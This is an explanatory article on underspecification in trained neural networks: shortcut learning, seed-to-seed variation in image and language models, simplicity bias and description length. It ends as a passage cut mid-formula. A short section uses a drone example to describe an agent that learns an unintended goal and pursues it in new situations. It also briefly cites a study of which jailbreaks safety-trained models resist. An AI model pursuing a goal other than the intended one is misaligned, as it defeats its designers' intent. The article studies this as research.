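# Underspecification in trained neural networks and how their goals extend beyond training

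## What training data can leave undecided

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that score equally well on data like the training data. Such models nearly agree on every kind of case their makers have tested, but they may disagree sharply on others. The idea is older than deep learning. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, though according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), he did not think he was the first to notice it. The main reference for neural networks is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a large study by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, most of them at Google. They found underspecification in every deep learning application they examined, from image recognition to predictions from hospital records.

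Underspecification matters because people rarely use a model on data exactly like its training data. It matters more when the model is an agent, a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, because the training data can then leave the goal undecided.

### Training, held-out tests and distribution shift

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. To train one to recognise animals, engineers show it labelled photographs, measure how far its outputs are from the labels, and change the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many thousands of times. A network with enough weights could memorise its training photographs and fail on all others, so the engineers hold back a random part of the collection and measure accuracy on that. Because the split is random, the held-out photographs come from the same distribution as the training photographs, with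 the same cameras, places and photographers' habits. A high score is therefore good evidence that the network will do well on future photographs of that kind.

High accuracy on held-out data is much weaker evidence of how a network will behave on data that differs from its training data. In a toy experiment described in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. A network could solve the original task in at least three ways: by shape,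 by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three work on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which one the network learned.

Moving the stars is a distribution shift, a change from the kinds of situation in a model's training. Some shifts change only which inputs appear, while others also change the right answer to a given input. The star example is the first, milder kind, because a star at the top left is still a star. Most of the cases that matter here are also of this kind.

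Shifts of this sort can also cause many errors outside the laboratory. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) took photographs from twenty automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on those from ten locations. It misclassified 19% of pictures taken at the same locations on other days and 41% of pictures from nine new locations, although the region and the species were the same. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so the background was probably not the only cause.

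### The near-optimal set

A fall in accuracy after a shift does not by itself show underspecification, since every model that fits the data might fall in the same way. The definition needs a statement about all the models that training could have produced. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, supply one. Let F be the class of functions under consideration, for instance everything a given network can compute with some setting of its weights. Let p be the training distribution, and let L(f) be the risk of a function f, meaning its average loss on examples from p. For a small threshold ε, the near-optimal set is

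F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

A task is underspecified when the training procedure could return functions that all do almost perfectly on the training distribution but behave differently outside it. The training distribution includes examples that no one has yet collected, as well as those in the training set.

We cannot use held-out accuracy to choose among the functions in the set. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, any two functions f and g from the set are each wrong with probability at most ε. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree with probability at most 2ε. If ε is 0.001, they will disagree on average on at most 20 pictures in a held-out test of 10,000, and their true accuracies will differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. A larger test would measure that difference more precisely, but it would not show how f and g behave on pictures that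 p never produces, because they can give any answers on those pictures without changing L.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to do the task as desired. A model that labels birds should go by shape and ignore colour and texture, whereas for traffic signs it can be sensible to prioritise colour and texture over shape. Since no general rule about good features fits both cases, someone has to fill the gap with knowledge about the task.

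More data of the same kind does not resolve underspecification. *ExpEvolve* (2026) describes a simple case with two possible worlds. One feature is stable in the first world and another in the second, but both predict the label perfectly on the public benchmark. Each model therefore gets the same score in either world, and benchmark results cannot be used to tell which model to deploy, however many are collected. Collecting data in several places helps only if the places differ in ways that affect whether the shortcut works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the same shortcut works in all of them, the data does not show that it is unstable.

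Varied training data does seem to help in practice. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark built from real-world shifts, provides several training domains for each task and a validation set from a shifted domain. Excluding two datasets that measured shifted performance on small subgroups, the standard deviation of the results averaged 2.0 percentage points before the shift and 2.6 after it. *WILDS* tentatively attributes the small size of this increase to the extra domains. How much a task leaves undecided therefore depends on the available data as well as on the use of neural networks.

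### A worked example: forecasting an epidemic

D'Amour and colleagues begin with a model that has only two unknown numbers, and there one can write the near-optimal set down exactly. The model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. Infected people pass the disease on at a rate β per day and stay infectious for D days on average, so that

dI/dt = (β · S/N − 1/D) · I.

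Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. A forecaster who sees only early case counts can estimate this rate, but not β or D separately. If the rate is 0.2 a day, cases double about every three and a half days, and every pair of values with β = 0.2 + 1/D fits the counts equally well.

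The reproduction number R, the number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible, equals βD. Along the line of fitting pairs it is therefore 1 + 0.2D, and it depends entirely on the quantity that the counts leave open. The height of the epidemic follows from R alone. Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, derive it by writing S and I as fractions of the population and showing that S + I − (ln S)/R stays constant throughout. At the start S is about 1 and I about 0, so the constant is 1. Infections peak when each case infects exactly one other person, which happens at S = 1/R. Substituting that value gives a peak of

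1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

Two pairs from the line show how much is at stake.

| | Slow, long infection | Fast, short infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Infectious period D, in days | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth rate β − 1/D, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reproduction number R | 3 | 1.4 |
| Infected at once, at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |
| Infected at some time | 94% | 51% |

A hospital planner would want to know which column describes the disease, but the early counts look the same in both. The curves begin to separate once a tenth of the population has caught the disease, when growth has slowed to 0.17 a day in the left column and 0.13 in the right. By then the forecast is much less useful.

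D'Amour and colleagues simulated this situation. They generated an epidemic from the model itself, so that the form of the model was correct, and fitted β and D to the early part by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction that trains neural networks. The fitted values depended on the starting value of D. Different starting values led to forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, even though all of them fit the observed cases equally well. To deal with this problem, epidemiologists also use evidence other than case counts. Studies of the virus in patients help determine D, and surveys of how often people meet help determine β.

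### When the data favour the wrong feature

Models can also fail after a shift because the best model for the training distribution uses a spurious feature, a property that predicts the right answer in training but not after the shift. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, which involves ties between models.

Their example comes from dermatology, where doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they find suspicious. A network trained on such photographs came to rely heavily on the ink. The ink carries real information, partly because doctors can feel the lesion as well as see it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* notes that touch matters in judging how thick a melanoma is. A network that ignored the ink would lose that information and score worse on held-out photographs. In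 use, though, the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis before anyone has drawn anything, and ink near a harmless mole can make a false alarm more likely.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which the data do favour one feature over another, but the favoured feature is the less reliable one. A quantity Y equals a cause X₁ plus noise with variance 10, and a second measurement X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. Predicting Y from X₁ alone leaves an error variance of 10. Adding X₂, which is an effect of Y, reduces the error variance to about 0.9. Any procedure that minimises error will therefore put most of its weight on X₂, and its predictions will go badly wrong if something later disturbs X₂.

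Cows and camels, a common example in this literature, can show either failure or neither, depending on the photographs. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background are both perfect. This is underspecification, because the near-optimal set contains both the good model and the bad one. In the original thought experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues, most but not all of the cows are on grass, say 90%. A classifier that uses only the background then misclassifies the other 10% of cows, and a strict threshold excludes it from the near-optimal set. If instead many of the animals are too blurred to identify, the background adds information that the animal does not provide, and the best available model will use it, as in the case of the ink.

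If the data favour the bad feature, two models trained in the same way should show the same defect, and avoiding it lowers held-out accuracy somewhat. If the data don't favour either feature, retraining can produce models with different defects, and a model with the right feature need not score any lower. Lee and colleagues observe that when both classifiers are perfect, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to decide between them.

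### Inductive bias, seeds and the extension of a goal

When many models fit the training data equally well, training still returns only one. Whatever leads a learning procedure to prefer that model over the others is called its inductive bias. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) connects this idea with David Hume's question of what justifies inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. It traces the definition to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 also proved that a learner without any such bias can do no better than memorise its examples. Inductive bias is therefore necessary for learning and not a defect in itself, though it can be good or bad for a given task.

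The architecture partly determines which solution a network learns when the data allow several. The network that sorted stars from moons by position was fully connected, so each unit had a separate weight for every part of the picture. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights all over the picture, could not have learned that shortcut from the same data. Such a design excludes some functions altogether. Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives more importance to soft biases, which exclude nothing but favour some solutions over others, often those with shorter descriptions. His example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that rises steeply for the higher powers. Fitting it to points on a straight line produces that line, even though the polynomial could also curve between the points and still pass through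 all of them.

Chance also affects which model training produces. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. D'Amour and colleagues report that changing only the seed can be enough to produce models that rely on different shortcuts. Their epidemic example shows how seed and bias interact. Each fit started from a random value of D, which determined its forecast. The distribution those values were drawn from determined which forecasts were common.

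Training data can leave an agent's goal undecided. A drone might learn by trial and error to fly to cows, with a reward each time it hovers over one. If the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand in every training flight, "fly to the cows" and "fly to the grass" require the same flights, which earn the same reward. On a coast where the cows are lying on the beach below a green hillside, the two goals require different flights, and the drone may carry out either with perfect skill. The extension of a goal is how it applies to situations that training did not cover, and the training flights do not determine it here. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution used in training. Training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues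 the unintended objective elsewhere.

D'Amour and colleagues write that a procedure sensitive only to held-out performance returns an "arbitrarily chosen predictor" from the near-optimal set of predictors. The choice is arbitrary in the sense that performance does not determine it, but it can still follow a pattern. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict from an agent's course of training which goals it will favour in new environments.

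## How differently identically trained models behave

In the epidemic example, we can write down every pair of values that fits the early case counts. Nobody can do the same for a network with millions of weights, but researchers can sample from its near-optimal set by training it many times on the same data, changing only the seed. They check that the resulting models score almost equally on held-out data, then compare them on a different kind of data. If the models behave differently there, the training did not determine that behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues turned this into a general method in 2020 and used it on image, language and medical models. One of the clearest results, from 2019, concerns English grammar.

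### A hundred copies of one language model

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is first pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text and then fine-tuned on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples, so the runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small output layer.

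On held-out sentence pairs, the accuracy of the 100 models ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like this one, which swap the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would score 50%. A model that scores 0% answers "yes" every time, as it would if it had learned that a sentence implies any other sentence made of its words, a shortcut that often works on the training data.

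Researchers had seen such variation before, in artificial tasks. In one 2018 experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, 50 networks learned to replace symbols in a sequence. All of them scored above 99% on familiar sequences, but on the new test with the most variation, their scores ranged from almost 0% to over 90%. The designers of those tasks had deliberately left certain examples out of the training data. BERT's behavior varied even though its training sentences came from an ordinary collection that nobody had designed to mislead. McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can reach many solutions equally easily, so small accidents determine which one a network ends up with. They point out that children hear very different sentences and still arrive at much the same grammar.

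### Three tests on image models

D'Amour and colleagues check three things, because a wide spread of scores on an unusual test does not by itself prove that a task is underspecified. First, they compare the spread with the spread on held-out data or with the gaps between different kinds of model. Second, they check whether held-out scores predict scores on the unusual test. If the models that do slightly better on held-out data also do better on the unusual test, the models were not really equal, and a stricter threshold ε would have separated them. Third, they check whether the differences are systematic, because any finite test will favour some models by luck.

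Their main image experiment used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one set of weights pretrained on a much bigger collection. The BiT copies differed in their seeds and in how the procedure set the initial values of the new weights. They then ran both groups on two harder tests. ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet test photographs with artificial damage, such as pixelation or simulated snow. ObjectNet contains new photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

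| | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Standard deviation between models | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Accuracy on pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Standard deviation between models | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Standard deviation between models | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Two models disagree, on ImageNet | 16% | 6% |
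| Two models disagree, on ObjectNet | 51% | 25% |

The pixelated photographs give the strongest result. The standard deviation of accuracy (as a proportion) across identically trained ResNet-50 models rose from 0.001 on ImageNet to 0.024 on pixelated versions of the same photographs. Because the photographs are the same, a smaller test set cannot explain the increase. A model's accuracy on the clean photographs also did not clearly predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

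The contrast with ImageNet was less dramatic on ObjectNet, where the spread in accuracy was about twice as large for ResNet-50 and five times as large for BiT. The BiT models' ImageNet accuracy also partly predicted their ObjectNet accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.47). To check whether chance could explain the differences among the models, D'Amour and colleagues calculated how much accuracy would vary if the errors fell at random among them. The spread on ImageNet was about what chance would produce, but the spread on ObjectNet was much wider (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and lower for BiT).

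Later work with far more runs supports this contrast. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 copies of an image network on a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10. The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. Almost all of this difference was luck, because when Jordan split the test set in two, the top quarter of models on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ImageNet itself and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The models therefore really did differ on the sketches, though they were nearly equal on familiar data. Jordan did not find out why they differed more on the sketches.

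### Why disagreement is a weaker sign

Two ResNet-50 models that differ only in their random seed give different labels to about half of the ObjectNet photographs. Whenever two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so a harder test leaves more room for disagreement. From ImageNet to ObjectNet, ResNet-50's error rate rose from 24% to 74% and its disagreement rate from 16% to 51%, so both roughly tripled. BiT's error rate rose by a factor of about 3.5 and its disagreement rate by a factor of about 4.

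This rate of disagreement is close to what one would expect from networks in general. Jordan cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each one is wrong. ObjectNet also covers only 113 of ImageNet's classes, and on ImageNet photographs of those classes the ResNet-50 models already disagreed 25% of the time. Most of the extra disagreement therefore reflects the difficulty of ObjectNet. The evidence that the models learned different things comes from differences in accuracy that chance cannot explain and from tests for a particular shortcut.

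### Unseen cameras and gender stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues also tested medical imaging models. They trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease, using photographs from four types of camera. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a fifth type than on the standard test set. Some of the extra variation could come from the smaller sample (287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test), but a statistical test suggested that sample size did not explain all of it (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave equally reliable probabilities for every familiar camera, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new one. The evidence was weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation was hard to explain by sampling noise for only one type, and D'Amour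 and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" pretrained BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. To test whether a model used gender as a shortcut, the paper compared its similarity rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". It repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences in rating with the share of women in each profession. A model that ignored gender would show no correlation. Across the 100 models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while scores on the task itself stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

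A second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, gave similar results. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In both tasks, accuracy was at most weakly related to reliance on gender. The training data therefore allowed models to use the stereotype but did not require it, so this case differs from the ink on the skin photographs.

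Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, especially in the pronoun task. McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT, so they had probably missed some of the variation, as they suspected. When D'Amour and colleagues repeated that experiment with their five versions, they found that both pretraining and fine-tuning affected the results. They also tried other language tests, with spelling mistakes, negations or irrelevant phrases. A model's score on one kind of test was usually a poor predictor of its score on another, so one cannot simply keep the "good" seeds and discard the rest.

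### Larger models and more varied data

Since 2020, researchers have asked whether these differences shrink as language models grow. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of Pythia, a family of small open language models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was largely consistent, with models improving at similar times, reaching similar accuracy and representing grammatical information in similar ways. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in training error.

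Agreement on individual answers was weaker. Models trained from two seeds scored about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though models this small also make many mistakes. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large variation in measured gender bias, but they attribute it to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models. That objection may apply to some of the earlier results on stereotypes, but it is harder to apply to the clusters that D'Amour and colleagues found among models from the same pretraining run. They also found that the main pattern of difference among 20 fine-tuned models was related to how many women work in each profession, which random measurement error would not produce.

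Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to follow how similar the models were during training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, a word or a piece of one). If two models assign the probabilities p(s) and q(s) to each candidate s, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

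Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) ),

summed over all candidates. It is zero when the models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and over a sample of held-out text, and found four phases:

- Until about step 16 of training, all the models give nearly equal probability to every word, and little changes.
- From step 16 to 256 they quickly become more alike, because all of them learn how common each word is.
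- From step 256 to about 2,000 they move apart as they begin to use the preceding words. Every model is getting better at prediction during this time, but in its own way.
- After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest do not, and finish about as far apart as they started.

Even in the larger models, predictions remained less similar for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for common words such as "the". Some convergence is expected, since models that predicted ordinary text perfectly would all assign the same probabilities to it, though they could still differ on unusual text.

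Some direct evidence suggests that larger models also agree more on new kinds of input. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used hundreds of seeds to train small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the networks grew, more seeds landed in the successful group. Networks with a single layer never managed the longer numbers, even though they added familiar lengths perfectly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw a related pattern in Pythia. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Both experiments concern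 abilities, so they do not show that larger models would agree when two different rules both work and neither needs a larger network.

Large differences between seeds also occur in much bigger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with about 2 billion weights six times, with different seeds, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. On held-out audiobooks, the share of words the model got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, it differed by 8.57 points, and the seed with the best score on audiobooks had the worst score there. Three runs with a decoder of 8 billion weights gave gaps of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice. All the runs started from identical weights, and most of the variation remained when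 dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, was switched off. The order of the training examples was therefore probably the main cause.

When Ginjala and colleagues made their training data more varied by adding 500 hours of more difficult recordings, the seed mattered much less on most of their measures of fairness between groups of speakers, although it still had some effect. Training for longer, by going through the original recordings three times instead of once, made the differences between seeds somewhat larger.

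How much the seed matters also depends on the behaviour measured. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested how strongly three language models agreed with Democratic positions after further training on mixtures of political text. Three seeds produced the same overall pattern, with typical standard deviations between 0.012 and 0.076 in the agreement score. That comparison used topics covered in training, where one would expect the models to be most alike. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 small models and found that the requests a safety-trained model refuses depend more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe. Different runs on the same data still correlated at about 0.81.

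### What a change of seed cannot reveal

Differences between models trained with different random seeds can reveal underspecification, but they give only a lower bound on it. Even if the models all behave alike, other solutions may fit the data equally well, and the training procedure may never reach them.

D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative for this reason. Engineers also choose an optimiser, a learning rate and a way of representing the data, often out of habit, and other choices might produce near-optimal models that no change of seed would. One of their simpler examples involves linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes, for which engineers must pick one genetic variant from each group of closely correlated variants. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models with different picks. All performed similarly on British people, who supplied the training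 data, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The usual rule for choosing variants, which yields only one of the 1,000 models, did slightly better than random picks on the British data and no better on the rest.

The most important limitation of this method is that it misses biases shared by every run. McCoy and colleagues also tested their 100 models on passive sentences. For example, given that a student was stopped by a doctor, a model had to decide whether the student stopped the doctor. No model scored above 4%, so retraining does not reveal whether a better solution exists. The results fit two explanations. The data may favour the shortcut, so that avoiding it would reduce accuracy. Alternatively, a model that properly understood the passive may score just as well on held-out sentences, but BERT's inductive bias leads every run to the same mistake.

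Telling these cases apart requires changing something other than the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the hospital records of American veterans, using five seeds for each of three network designs. They altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell and became more uneven, so the models had been relying partly on hospital routine, such as when staff usually order tests. Two versions that differed only in the seed changed their decisions to different degrees and mostly for different patients. This showed that the training process did not determine how much a model relied on routine, but it did not show whether a model could do without it. In a preliminary experiment, they then trained a model without any record of the time, and it scored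 just as well on held-out patients.

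## What selects one model among those that fit

Retraining a network with new seeds shows how much its behaviour depends on chance. It doesn't explain why all the runs sometimes generalise the same way, as when all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models failed on passive sentences. These shared tendencies come from inductive bias. The most studied inductive bias is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit data with functions that have short descriptions. This bias often helps, since the patterns people want networks to learn are usually much simpler than a random assignment of labels, but it can also lead a network to ignore the feature its designers care about.

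### A digit and a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong the preference for simple features can be. They joined handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so a network could learn the task from the digit, the photograph or both. All four standard image networks they trained reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Randomising the digits in the test pictures reduced accuracy to chance, while randomising the photographs had no effect.

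The two features were not quite equally predictive, because one of these networks reached only 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues therefore also built artificial data in which each example was a list of numbers, any one of which was enough to determine the class. A single threshold on the first number separated the classes. Along each of the other numbers, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, so a classifier needed several thresholds. The networks could learn to classify perfectly from the banded numbers when the first number was missing. When it was present, they used only that number, even with 249 banded numbers available. Combining several independently trained networks did not help, because each had learned to rely on the first number.

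In a further experiment, the first number predicted the class only 95% of the time, while each banded number still predicted it perfectly. The networks still used only the first number and scored about 95% on held-out data, even though the same networks could learn a more accurate model when the first number was missing. Simplicity bias can therefore favor a simpler model over a more accurate one, at least on data built to provoke the bias.

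Researchers have since used similar pictures to study the effect and to test methods that train several models to disagree. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) paired all ten digits with ten kinds of photograph, and the networks again relied mainly on the digits. The paper suggests that once simple features are enough to classify the training set, a network loses any information about the other features that was present in its random initial weights, and its experiments gave this idea some support.

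### Why random networks favour simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for the origin of the preference in networks small enough to analyse. Their networks take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. If the training set contains the answers for 64 combinations, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit it perfectly, because the other 64 answers can be anything. Most of these functions would do badly on held-out combinations, so this set is much larger than the near-optimal set. For any unseen combination, half of the functions that fit answer yes and half answer no, so a learner that picked one at random would do no better than guessing.

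Networks do much better than that on simple tasks. To find out why, Mingard and colleagues filled a ten-layer network with random weights 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured the complexity K of a function by how far a standard compression method, Lempel–Ziv, could shorten its list of 128 answers. The probability that random weights produce a function f fell roughly as

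P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)).

A particular function with a complexity of 20 bits is then about a thousand times as likely as one of 30 bits. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so there are also about a thousand times as many at 30 bits. The two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. If every function were equally likely instead, one picked at random would almost certainly be complex.

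Bayes' rule shows what training data add to this. If S is the training set, every function that fails to fit S drops to probability zero, and every function that fits has its probability divided by the same number, P(S). For two functions f and g that both fit,

P(f | S) / P(g | S) = P(f) / P(g).

The training data rule out functions that don't fit but leave the relative probabilities of the rest as they were before training. This calculation assumes that weights are drawn at random until a network fits the data. Engineers train networks differently, so Mingard and colleagues compared the calculation with networks trained by gradient descent from 1,000 random starts. It matched the main pattern in the complexity of the functions that training found.

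They also weakened the bias to see whether performance would suffer. In networks whose units use an S-shaped function called tanh, larger initial weights make complex functions more likely. Networks that started with larger weights usually settled on functions more complex than the correct one, and made many more errors when the correct function was simple. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network usually produced one of them. When the correct function was itself very complex, networks did poorly with either size of initial weights. Larger initial weights also raised error rates on handwritten digits and small photographs, although those networks were too large for the probabilities to be calculated directly.

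If something like this formula holds for larger networks, it would explain why retraining sometimes changes a model's behaviour and sometimes does not. A rule that is 20 bits shorter than its rival is favoured by about a million to one, so almost every run will produce it. If it is only 2 bits shorter, the odds are four to one, and some seeds will produce the rival.

### Description length and the amount of data

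In the Boolean experiments, a function either fitted the training set or did not. Usually, candidates fit to different degrees, and a learner must trade simplicity against accuracy. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) calculates this trade-off with the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data.

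Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of N pictures to a receiver who already has the pictures. The sender first describes a model p, which takes L(p) bits, and then uses its predictions to encode the labels. A label to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a label to which it gave 1/8 costs three. The whole message therefore has a length of

L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

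where the sum runs over all the pictures x and their labels y. Part of the sum is unavoidable, because some labels remain uncertain even to someone who knows the true probabilities. That part is the same for every model. The rest is the average number of extra bits per example that p needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, measured here between the model and the truth. Writing it as D(p), and leaving out the part that all models share, the expected cost is

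total cost = L(p) + N · D(p).

An ideal learner of this kind picks the model with the lowest total. The total includes the model's description only once, but errors can add to it with every example, so the learner picks short, crude models for small datasets and longer, more accurate ones for large datasets.

An invented example shows how the choice changes. A spurious model, which uses the background of a picture, takes 100 bits to describe and requires 0.2 extra bits per example. A robust model, which uses the animal, takes 1,000 bits to describe and requires 0.02 extra bits per example. A full model also uses every local detail that helps predict the label, such as the marks of a particular camera. It takes 10,000 bits to describe and requires no extra bits per example.

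| Training examples | Spurious model | Robust model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,020 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 20,100 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 450,000 | 90,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,100 | 21,000 | 10,000 |

The learner changes from one model to the next when the saving on errors has paid for the longer description, which happens at

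N = (difference in L) / (difference in D).

This gives 5,000 examples (900 / 0.18) for the first switch and 450,000 (9,000 / 0.02) for the second. The first switch makes the model more reliable after a shift, but the second may make it less reliable, because the camera marks can mean something else, or nothing, in a new place. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes keep a model from learning complex but unreliable cues.

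### Coloured digits and watermarks

A test of the theory used a task in which a network must decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digits are red or green, and the pictures come from two "environments". Red indicates "at least 5" in one environment and "under 5" in the other, and green indicates the reverse. If three quarters of the pictures come from one environment, colour alone predicts the label 75% of the time. The digit's shape predicts it perfectly but is harder to learn. Under the theory, networks should use colour when they have few examples and shape when they have more.

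In a second version, half of the pictures come from each environment, so colour alone does not predict the label. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels, which limits a network that uses only the shape to 85% accuracy. Each picture carries a watermark, a column of black and white pixels along one edge, drawn from a set of 50 patterns for each environment. A network that memorises all 100 patterns can tell which environment a picture comes from, and so what its colour means, which lets it predict every label. The theory implies that networks should use the shape at first, then switch to colour and the watermark once they have enough data to make memorising the patterns worthwhile.

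To compare these predictions with real networks, they needed a value of L for each feature. They trained networks on versions of the data in which only that feature carried information, and measured how quickly the networks learned. The reasoning again involves a sender and a receiver, who this time share a learning algorithm instead of a finished model. The sender transmits the labels one at a time, and after each label both of them retrain on everything sent so far. The early labels are expensive because the network still predicts badly. The extra bits spent before the network reaches its final accuracy measure how much it had to learn, so

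L(p) ≈ Σ [ log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ],

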